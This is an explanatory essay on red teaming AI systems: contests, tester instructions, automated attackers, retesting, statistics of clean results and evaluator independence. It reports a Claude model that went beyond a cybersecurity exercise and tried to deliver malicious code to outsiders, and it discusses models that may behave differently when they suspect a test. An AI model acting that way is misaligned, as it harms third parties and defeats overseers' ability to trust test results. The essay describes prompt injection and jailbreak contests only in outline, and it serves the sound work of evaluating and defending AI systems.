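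Bringing in outsiders has some less obvious drawbacks. Knowledge of a new jailbreak could help criminals if it spreads before the company fixes the problem. Testers with their own research or business interests also get to see a model before their competitors do, which Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". A company may prefer its own staff when a product is secret or there are legal obstacles to sharing it.

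In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, to get more outside help. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the most serious failures involve specialist subjects, languages or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully cover. The company gave unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also building a network of specialists who can take part directly in its red teaming.

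At least two of the gifts were small. The University of Washington received $25,000 for the work of Emily Tseng, who leads its Sociotechnical Safety Lab (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU received the same amount for its Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026). Because the gifts are unrestricted, they protect the laboratories' independence, but no laboratory has to test a Microsoft product. The network of specialists is more likely than the gifts to affect the company's test plans.

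A contest lets sponsors choose the problem and pay for successful attacks. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its public Arena, where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the relaunch came with a contest with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it.

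When the Arena opened in September 2024, the targets were mostly chatbots, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because a contestant may have to plant hidden text on a website or post an image where the agent will find it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this, although the Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members.

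If Fredrikson is right, the contestants who remain may be more like professional attackers and less like ordinary users. That suits a contest about hijacking agents. Such a contest would be a poor way to find out whether a chatbot gives bad advice to a recent widow, because it offers no prize for asking ordinary questions.

### Which version the testers see

Every model on Gray Swan's public Arena has its guardrails in place. In the company's private contests for AI laboratories, vetted participants under confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models without guardrails. The two kinds of contest test different things, even when the underlying model is the same. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access.

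| Version | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safety measures | Its emerging abilities, early enough to influence its training | How the product will behave, and abilities that appear only after further training |
| Unreleased model with some safety measures | Whether it refuses, and what further training has added | How the finished product will behave |
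| Unreleased model with safety measures in both model and system | Whether some of the system's other defences work | How the company will detect abuse and enforce its rules |
| Released system | How all the defences and connected tools work for real users | Anything that could have protected its first users |

OpenAI chooses which version of a model to give testers according to the purpose of the campaign. The version with the fewest defences is the easiest to attack, and testing it helps show what a determined attacker might gain by getting past the defences. But the findings may be obsolete by the time the company has added its safety measures, and testers can underestimate a model without its later training because it is harder to use.

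A company that buys access to somebody else's model can usually test its own product before and after release, but it may be unable to test early versions of the model, which belong to the supplier. For those versions, its plan has to rely on whatever test results the supplier chose to publish.

The interface also affects what testers try. OpenAI has given some testers API access, which makes it easy to send thousands of prompts from their own programs. Others have used the product itself, as customers would. The company has also built platforms that show several answers to the same prompt side by side, so testers can see how much the answers vary.

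### How instructions change the findings

OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model, its known limits and existing safeguards, the risks to focus on, and how to report results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues examined how much such instructions affect the outcome in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026).

A review of 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the expertise expected of testers and the time allowed, which ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Testers in one exercise simply had to make the AI behave badly, while those in another were given a particular risk and a list of its subcategories. Some instructions were a single sentence, and others had more than 500 words. Instructions for people often included things they must not do, while those for AI attackers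 often included a statement that the attacker had no ethical limits.

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison.

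All the attackers were simulated. GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open-weight model, wrote 100 prompts for each of the 45 sets, and an automatic method then refined them. Feffer and colleagues used the prompts against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. They removed the cases in which a model failed to respond properly, which left 20,812. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
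|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more precisely / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of precision varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for loss of autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger makes a model with strong safeguards refuse. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with the broadest instructions and about 5% with either of the narrower versions.

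They suggest that length matters because short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium-length ones may restrict it without helping much. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition of harm may trigger a refusal. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

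The researchers fitted a statistical model to compare the sizes of the effects. Switching to a different target typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and switching to a different type of harm changed them by about 1.24. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, these factors would raise the chance to about 21% and 20% respectively. The type of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model being attacked. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in success, and adding the target, the type of harm and the original instructions raised this to only about 10%.

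The researchers found the same main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target, although it attacked more successfully and resisted attacks better. The patterns are therefore less likely to have come from a quirk of one small model. People might still react differently, because they can ask the organiser what an instruction means, get bored with it or ignore it.

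The evidence is stronger for precision than for the other features, because the researchers deliberately varied only the type of harm and the level of detail. They measured length afterwards, and whether a set had examples or a definition depended on which of the five original texts it came from. The instructions with examples may have worked better for some other reason, such as their tone. Running 22,500 attacks doesn't rule this out, because there were only five original texts.

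An organiser should want new findings as well as a high success rate. Instructions with examples might produce many successful copies of those examples and nothing new. A team with the resources could give different testers different instructions and compare what they find. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe the instructions if the exact text would help attackers.

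### People and automated attackers

Software can try far more attacks than people could write. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that plans and runs attacks after an operator explains the aim in ordinary language. Their company, Dreadnode, makes the agent, so they have a commercial interest in the results. In their case study, the agent pursued 68 goals against Meta's Llama Scout model. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 attempts, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

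Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%, which matches their count of 573 "findings" in 674 attacks. But they also classify the outcomes as 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. By that count, the success rate was 59.5% for full jailbreaks, or 62.5% including partial successes. This leaves 152 findings unaccounted for, exactly the number they rated as low severity. The most likely explanation is that the software counted 152 refusals as minor findings.

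The paper's title promises a reduction "from weeks to hours", but the study did not compare the software with experts testing the same model by hand. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. They used one model, Kimi K2, both to write the attacks and to judge the answers, and they warn that automated judges can exaggerate how serious an answer is. Their software lets a person correct the verdicts, but reviewing all 573 findings at two minutes each would take about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks.

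Eleven of the practitioners in Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One practitioner used AI for a narrower purpose. He was testing how a system handled misinformation and had trouble finding enough convincing examples, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many ways. The rest of his team adopted the method.

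*PersonaTeaming* (2026) tries to give automated attacks some of the variety of a human team by assigning the attacking model different personas. Its attacks succeeded more often than those of a leading automated method, and the prompts stayed diverse. But a model playing a frightened pensioner can't report whether an answer would frighten a real pensioner. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites research that found a similar limit: automation covers more ground but misses the context that people need to recognise real harm. The paper favours using AI to support human testers.

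Microsoft's team divides the work in roughly this way, with people choosing the harms and judging the difficult answers. Feffer and colleagues point out that even a fully automated test depends on the person who wrote its instructions. A team should therefore run only as many attacks as its available experts can review, unless it is willing to leave most of the results to an automated judge.

### Recording, repairing and retesting

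OpenAI usually asks its testers to record each finding in a set format, which typically includes the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. The reasons help an engineer decide months later whether a new answer is as bad as the old one. Records are harder to keep when a conversation has many turns or an agent uses several tools, because the last message alone may not show what went wrong.

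The findings can then become the starting point for an automated test. Human red teamers found gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against misleading pictures, sexual images and images of self-harm. OpenAI took some of their prompts and had GPT-4 write more like them. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

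OWASP's manual treats remediation as a separate phase. According to NeuralTrust, the draft recommended that teams give defenders a way to detect every confirmed attack, and add successful attacks to the tests that run whenever programmers change the product. The programmers will then find out before their customers do if an old attack starts working again.

A retest should include variations of the original attack as well as the attack itself, because the developer may have blocked one wording and left the weakness in place. It should also include some similar requests that the policy allows, in case the repair has caused over-refusal. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and Dheekonda and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models remain vulnerable to new attacks even after several rounds. A plan should therefore reserve time for at least one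 more round after the first repairs.

### Obstacles inside the organisation

In practice, there may be no time left for another round. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a finding about the basic design can mean weeks of extra work and a missed launch date. On the fifth day of testing, one participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

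Another participant worked on AI software for weather prediction. His team got into the system through a back door and found that they could pause the weather sensors. The team also produced entertaining fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might work as social media promotion. Once the managers understood what the team had found, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw.

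Some organisations narrow the test plan so much that it can hardly find any problems. One expert tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of between four and five thousand sensitive words. A chatbot can pass such a test and still give terrible advice in polite language. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because that would be enough to avoid the regulator's attention.

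Red teams also tend to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers who work closely with the developers may know too much about the defences and look only where they expect to find a weakness. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most companies offered no formal psychological support.

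These are individual accounts from one country, and the managers might describe the same events differently. But the people who want to launch a product often control the budget and timetable for testing it, which is a clear conflict of interest. Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold people accountable for the risks it finds. A simple precaution is to agree before testing starts which findings would delay the launch and who can stop the tests. Teams could do this in OWASP's planning phase, when they already set their rules of engagement.

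### One assistant, two plans

Suppose a welfare office builds an assistant that answers questions about housing benefit, and follows the published steps to plan its tests. At first, only the office's 200 trained clerks use the assistant. It searches the rulebook, reads the claimant's file, including any letters the claimant has sent, and drafts an answer for the clerk to check. A year later, the office wants to offer a version to two million members of the public through its website. This version uses the same model and rulebook but can't open anyone's file.

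The office starts with the worst likely harm, which in both cases is that somebody entitled to help doesn't get it and loses their home. For the clerks' version, the team works backwards to a busy clerk who accepts a wrong draft. For the public version, it works backwards to a tenant who forgets to mention a disability, reads that she doesn't qualify and never applies. No clerk sees her case, so the office may never learn of the mistake.

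The team then considers who else could cause harm. A claimant could hide instructions in a letter to make the assistant recommend approval, and a clerk could look up a neighbour's file. The public version prevents both because it cannot access files. However, strangers can try to make an official government website produce something offensive or false. The priorities change as follows.

| Test | Change for the public version | Reason |
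|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions that omit an important fact | Up | Clerks know what to ask, but most claimants don't |
| Questions in other languages or with many spelling mistakes | Up | The clerks all wrote in the office's own language |
| Messages from people in distress | Up | There may be no clerk present to notice and help |
| Refusals of legitimate questions | Up | A clerk can consult the rulebook, but a claimant may give up |
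| Jailbreaks | Up | Anonymous strangers risk less than identifiable employees |
| Out-of-date rules and payment rates | Stays near the top | Both versions use the same rulebook |
| Hidden instructions in claimants' letters | Down | The public version doesn't read letters |
| Searches of files without a good reason | Down | The public version can't open files |
| Clerks who accept wrong drafts | Down | No clerk stands between the answer and the claimant |

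The tests that move down stay in the clerks' plan as long as the office runs that version. If the office later lets the public upload letters, the test for hidden instructions must move back up.

The office could test the clerks' version with just a few experienced clerks, a benefits lawyer and a security tester. Testing the public version also requires claimants, advisers from tenants' charities and people who speak the main local languages. The lawyer still judges the answers, because a claimant may find a wrong answer clear and helpful.

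The office bought its model from an AI company, so it probably can't test the early versions. It first tests the nearly finished website, which its testers use as claimants would, and tests again after release. Some testers get a short instruction to look for wrong answers about who qualifies. Others get a longer one with sample cases, and the office records which instruction led to each finding. When a question produces a wrong answer, software rewrites the question in 50 ways and collects the replies, and the lawyer reads a sample of them.

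Suppose the testers find that the assistant often wrongly tells disabled tenants that they don't qualify. For each case, they record the question, the answer, the correct rule and the likely harm. The developers then change the assistant so that it asks about disability before it answers. In the retest, the team repeats the original and rewritten questions. It also adds questions from people who don't qualify, because otherwise an assistant that told everyone to apply would pass.

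## What a red-team result can and cannot show

Suppose the welfare office's assistant wrongly tells a disabled tenant that she doesn't qualify, and does so again when a second tester repeats the question. This shows that the assistant can make this mistake. After the developers repair it, the team asks 520 new questions, and every answer is right. The repair may have worked, or the team may not have asked the question that would bring the mistake back.

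A reproducible failure proves that the failure is possible, but a clean result proves little without further premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources.

The asymmetry is less simple when the question is how often a system fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer either once in 100 questions or once in 200. The chance of 520 clean answers is about 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the chances are 95% and 97%, and a clean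 result gives the team almost no help in choosing between them.

Kaur correctly concludes that when failures are fairly common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, but this is easy to misread. A system that fails once in 100 questions should produce about five failures in 520, so seeing only one would still favour the lower of the two rates being compared. That doesn't make the failure harmless. One reproduced case is enough to establish that the system can fail in this way.

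### The argument from a clean result

An office that wants to launch its assistant because "the red team found nothing serious" is relying on five premises:

1. The tests covered the ways in which the system could do serious harm.
2. The testers were a match for the real adversaries.
3. The version they tested is the one the public will use.
4. The judges recognised serious failures when they saw them.
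5. The system behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If a premise is false, the system may still be safe, but the clean result is a poor reason to think so.

The earlier incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how easily a test can miss a failure it wasn't designed to look for. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to measure how well models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed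 unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. At a rate of nine in 43 runs, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such behaviour ((34/43)^5 ≈ 0.31).

A team can measure its coverage instead of assuming it. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness the team is looking for. Suppose a full campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a new system, the odds that the system is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, the same result would cut the odds by only a third. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the prompts aren't independent.

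These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any red team. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against those models. A control also works only for weaknesses that somebody already knows about.

The second premise is hard to defend because attackers can keep trying after the red team finishes testing. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A red team that finished in January could not have tried it. AISI also found that giving AI agents more computing power changes their measured capabilities, so a test that uses little computing power may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

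A company can compensate by giving its testers more access than attackers have. If skilled testers still fail, most outsiders will probably fail too. This helps with differences in skill and access, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of time. Nobody can directly check how closely tests match real attacks, either. Kaur compared two well-known collections of test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that they differed markedly. But those queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

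Testers often work on a different version of a system from the one the public uses, sometimes on purpose. AISI ran its exercise without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, so the result may make those products look less safe than they are. Testing a different version can also make a product look safer than it is. In an earlier set of tests, AISI found no instances of three Anthropic models sabotaging safety research, but one of the three was a preview of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic could still have changed before release. Developers can address this problem with fairly little effort by repeating a fixed set of tests on the release version and after every later update.

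Automated judges make many mistakes, but when a judge flags no answers, the only possible mistakes are failures it missed. People can check for these by reading a random sample of the answers. If they read 300 out of 10,000 and find no failures, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that the judge missed failures in less than 1% of answers. That could still be up to 100 failures, so they need to read more if a single one could cause somebody to lose their home.

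### When the model says it is being tested

AISI's investigation of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), provides the strongest recent evidence against the fifth premise. It put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which they could attack outsiders unconnected to the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both newer Claude models.

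The reasoning that the newer Claude models wrote while working also mentioned more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). This possibility came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. The newer models may have behaved better because Anthropic trained them better or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to either cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

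The finding makes the clean runs weaker evidence than their number suggests, but it doesn't show that the newer models would attack people outside a test. Suppose a model completes 3,000 runs without a failure but says in 90% of them that it may be in a test. Only the other 300 give the team much evidence of how it behaves when it has no such suspicion, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even 1% may be too low, because a model may not mention every suspicion in its written reasoning.

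Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour during a test as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. They accept that believing this could make a model misbehave more often than it would in real use, so the measured failure rate may be too high even though the failures are genuine.

The best way to defend the fifth premise is to make tests so similar to real use that the model can't tell the difference. OpenAI's replays of real conversations, described earlier, came close to this for a chatbot, but agents like those in AISI's exercises are harder to test this way.

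### The charge of "security theater"

Critics had doubts about red teaming well before models began to comment on their tests. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (January 2024), Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether the practice was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often left out the details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had dealt with the problems.

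This record doesn't prove that the exercises were theatre, since a developer can repair a model instead of withholding it. Feffer and his co-authors also acknowledged that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected mainly to using red teaming as a catch-all.

They also thought researchers paid too much attention to harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Of the 104 research papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms of this kind, while 19 dealt only with harms they considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. The division is less clear than they suggest. They put phishing material in the second group, but security teams send fake phishing emails to test their own staff.

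Later work has addressed some of the complaints, at least in theory. OWASP's manual offers a structure, Feffer's 2026 experiment measured the effect of instructions, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains when two attack success rates can be compared. A team that wants to run a careful exercise now has much better guidance than in 2024.

There has been less progress on the complaints about secrecy and consequences. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one measure reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. OpenAI promised in 2025 to let behavioural problems block a launch, but that is weaker evidence that red teaming has consequences than a published case of a red team stopping a launch.

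Some later critics have therefore repeated the charge that red teaming can be theatre. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that red teaming helps companies acknowledge a danger while showing they are already dealing with it. It adds that repeating an exercise doesn't necessarily widen its coverage if the organisers choose the team the same way each time. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, repairs the problems and checks that the repairs haven't caused new ones. By that standard, a company's report of its attacks can't show whether its red teaming was theatre, because that depends on what the company did afterwards.

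### How much does the answer add?

Even a failure that everyone accepts as real may make little practical difference. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears. Reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with a search engine and other ordinary tools, so readers can't tell how much the model added. Vaccaro and colleagues call this addition "harmful capability uplift" and want researchers to measure it in experiments, whereas Scale AI's graders, described earlier, estimate something similar by reading the answer.

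They recommend comparing at least three conditions:

- people working with web search and other ordinary tools, but without AI;
- the AI working alone;
- people working with the AI.

The first condition is the baseline. The second shows whether the people in the third contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work. The main measure, *U*, is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 5 means it increased performance fivefold.

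Nobody should build a weapon for an experiment, so researchers have to use safe substitute tasks and show that success at these predicts success at the dangerous ones. They also have to recruit enough people. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would cause concern, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Researchers who find no significant difference should then test whether they can rule out an increase of that size.

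A laboratory trial shows how demanding this is. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet and leading models with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five practical tasks chosen to represent the skills needed for potentially dangerous work with viruses.

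Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval would rule out the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but not a doubling. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, though the data were also consistent with no improvement. A red team that had collected fluent laboratory instructions from the same models could easily have expected a much larger effect.

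Hong and colleagues' trial, published in February 2026, tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what today's models add. Because large studies of people take months and models change much faster, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to forecast the uplift from new models, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying.

Their ratio also needs careful interpretation when few people succeed. If nobody in the baseline group completes the task and somebody with AI does, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny. But if 2% of people could succeed unaided, a baseline group of 76 would contain no successes about 22% of the time (0.98^76 ≈ 0.22). Researchers would then need a larger baseline group before concluding that people could not do the task without AI.

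The uplift objection is strong for misuse, where the danger lies in what a person does with the answer. It hardly applies to the email assistant, because the victim who clicks on the link loses a password regardless of what the scammer could have found on the web. It also doesn't apply to a reckless answer that harms the person who reads it. A red team therefore needs a baseline mainly for findings in which the user wants help doing harm.

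### Raising the cost of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft aim to make attacking a system cost more than the attacker would gain, a goal they take from the economics of cybersecurity. They don't expect to prove that the system is safe, so they mostly avoid having to argue for safety from a clean result. The red team attacks, the developers fix what it finds, and the team attacks again, in the hope that the attacks left after each round are more expensive.

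If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. The attack is worthwhile only if a success brings in more than that. If an attempt costs 10 cents and works one time in ten, a success costs $1. A fix that reduces the success rate to one in 1,000 raises the cost of a success to $100. That would deter a scammer who makes $50 from each victim, but not one who makes $500.

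On this view, a red team can be useful even if it always finds a way to make the system fail. If finding the first successful attack took an hour before the repairs and three weeks afterwards, the system has improved, although it still fails. But companies seldom publish the evidence needed to support a claim of this kind. None of the six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* came with a full account of its costs, so outsiders could not tell how expensive the attacks had been.

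Attackers can also share their work. One person may spend three weeks finding a jailbreak and then post it on a forum, where everybody else can use it without repeating the search. Automation can reduce the effort each attempt takes, and an attacker who wants to kill people won't weigh that effort against a financial return.

The uplift objection also applies here, because if an attacker can find equivalent instructions elsewhere for $20, raising the price of a jailbreak from $20 to $100 will send the attacker elsewhere without preventing the harm. Other harms involve no attacker, such as when a tenant misses out on housing benefit because of a wrong answer. Rounds of testing and repair can still make wrong answers rarer, but the developer has to measure how often they occur rather than the cost of an attack.

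### What outsiders need to know

The benefits lawyer on the welfare office's team can ask the testers what they did, but a tenants' charity that wants to judge the result has only the published report. The table combines items from the question bank in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and from Kaur's reporting template, and explains why an outsider would want them.

| What to disclose | What an outsider can judge from it |
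|---|---|
| The version tested, and which safeguards were on | Whether the result applies to the released product |
| The threat model, and the risks left untested | Whether the team looked for a harm or ignored it |
| The testers' expertise, instructions, time, tools and budget | Which adversaries and users they could imitate |
| The definition of a failure, and the judge's error rate | Whether "nothing serious" means what it seems to |
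| The number of independent trials and of failures | How high the failure rate could still be |
| The team's success rate against a known weakness | How much its failure to find anything is worth |
| The repairs, and the results of retesting them | Whether the problem has gone |
| Who saw the findings, and what they decided | Whether the test could affect the release |

It is easy to overestimate the number of independent trials, because test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt and the answers tend to be similar. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

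Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives an ambiguous count of failures. It recorded harmful output for four of 328 prompts, but the company had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. According to Kaur, readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which matters more to users because each of them receives a response. Anthropic could have resolved this by also publishing the number of harmful responses.

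Companies have good reason to withhold the wording of an attack that still works. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* accepts this but argues that a company could safely publish its costs and should name the significant risks it knowingly didn't test. Most of the other items in the table would hardly help a criminal. A company could give the sensitive details in confidence to a regulator or independent assessor.

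An assessor who has too little evidence to judge a system needs to be able to say so. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends allowing "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Without that option, an assessor who saw half the records and found no failures might have to choose between approving the system and reporting a fault that nobody had demonstrated.

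### When the developer chooses the testers

A developer that invites outside assessors usually chooses them and decides what they may see and whether they can come back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who need access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger it. Even if nobody threatens them, they might describe a serious failure as an "area for improvement" or leave a difficult subject until the next contract.

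*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites work showing that researchers who test a model without an invitation may lose their access or receive legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour" to protect such researchers. If only researchers on good terms with a company can study its models safely, even accurate published findings may give too favourable a picture.

Using employees instead creates a different conflict. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because doing so is against its interests, while an external team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. The paper suggests combining the two, with some obligation to disclose their recommendations.

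Developers' commitments to outside testing can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's framework, in which the company promises outside tests of its safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants them and if good testers are available. The company does not explicitly commit to letting anyone else repeat its own evaluations. A developer with such a policy could honestly say that it supports external testing and still release a model that no outsider had tested.

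*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes minimum conditions for independence. Evaluators should disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, control what they publish, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. These conditions address financial conflicts of interest better than other kinds. *Key Institutional Considerations* points out that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. The example of Scale AI also showed that independence from the developer doesn't make an evaluator neutral.

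AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 shows that a developer can cooperate without controlling the conclusions. Access to the unredacted records depended on an agreement between AISI and Anthropic, which let a few researchers from each read them. The two organisations discussed their findings but published separate analyses, so readers can see where they disagree about the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is also sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a further review.
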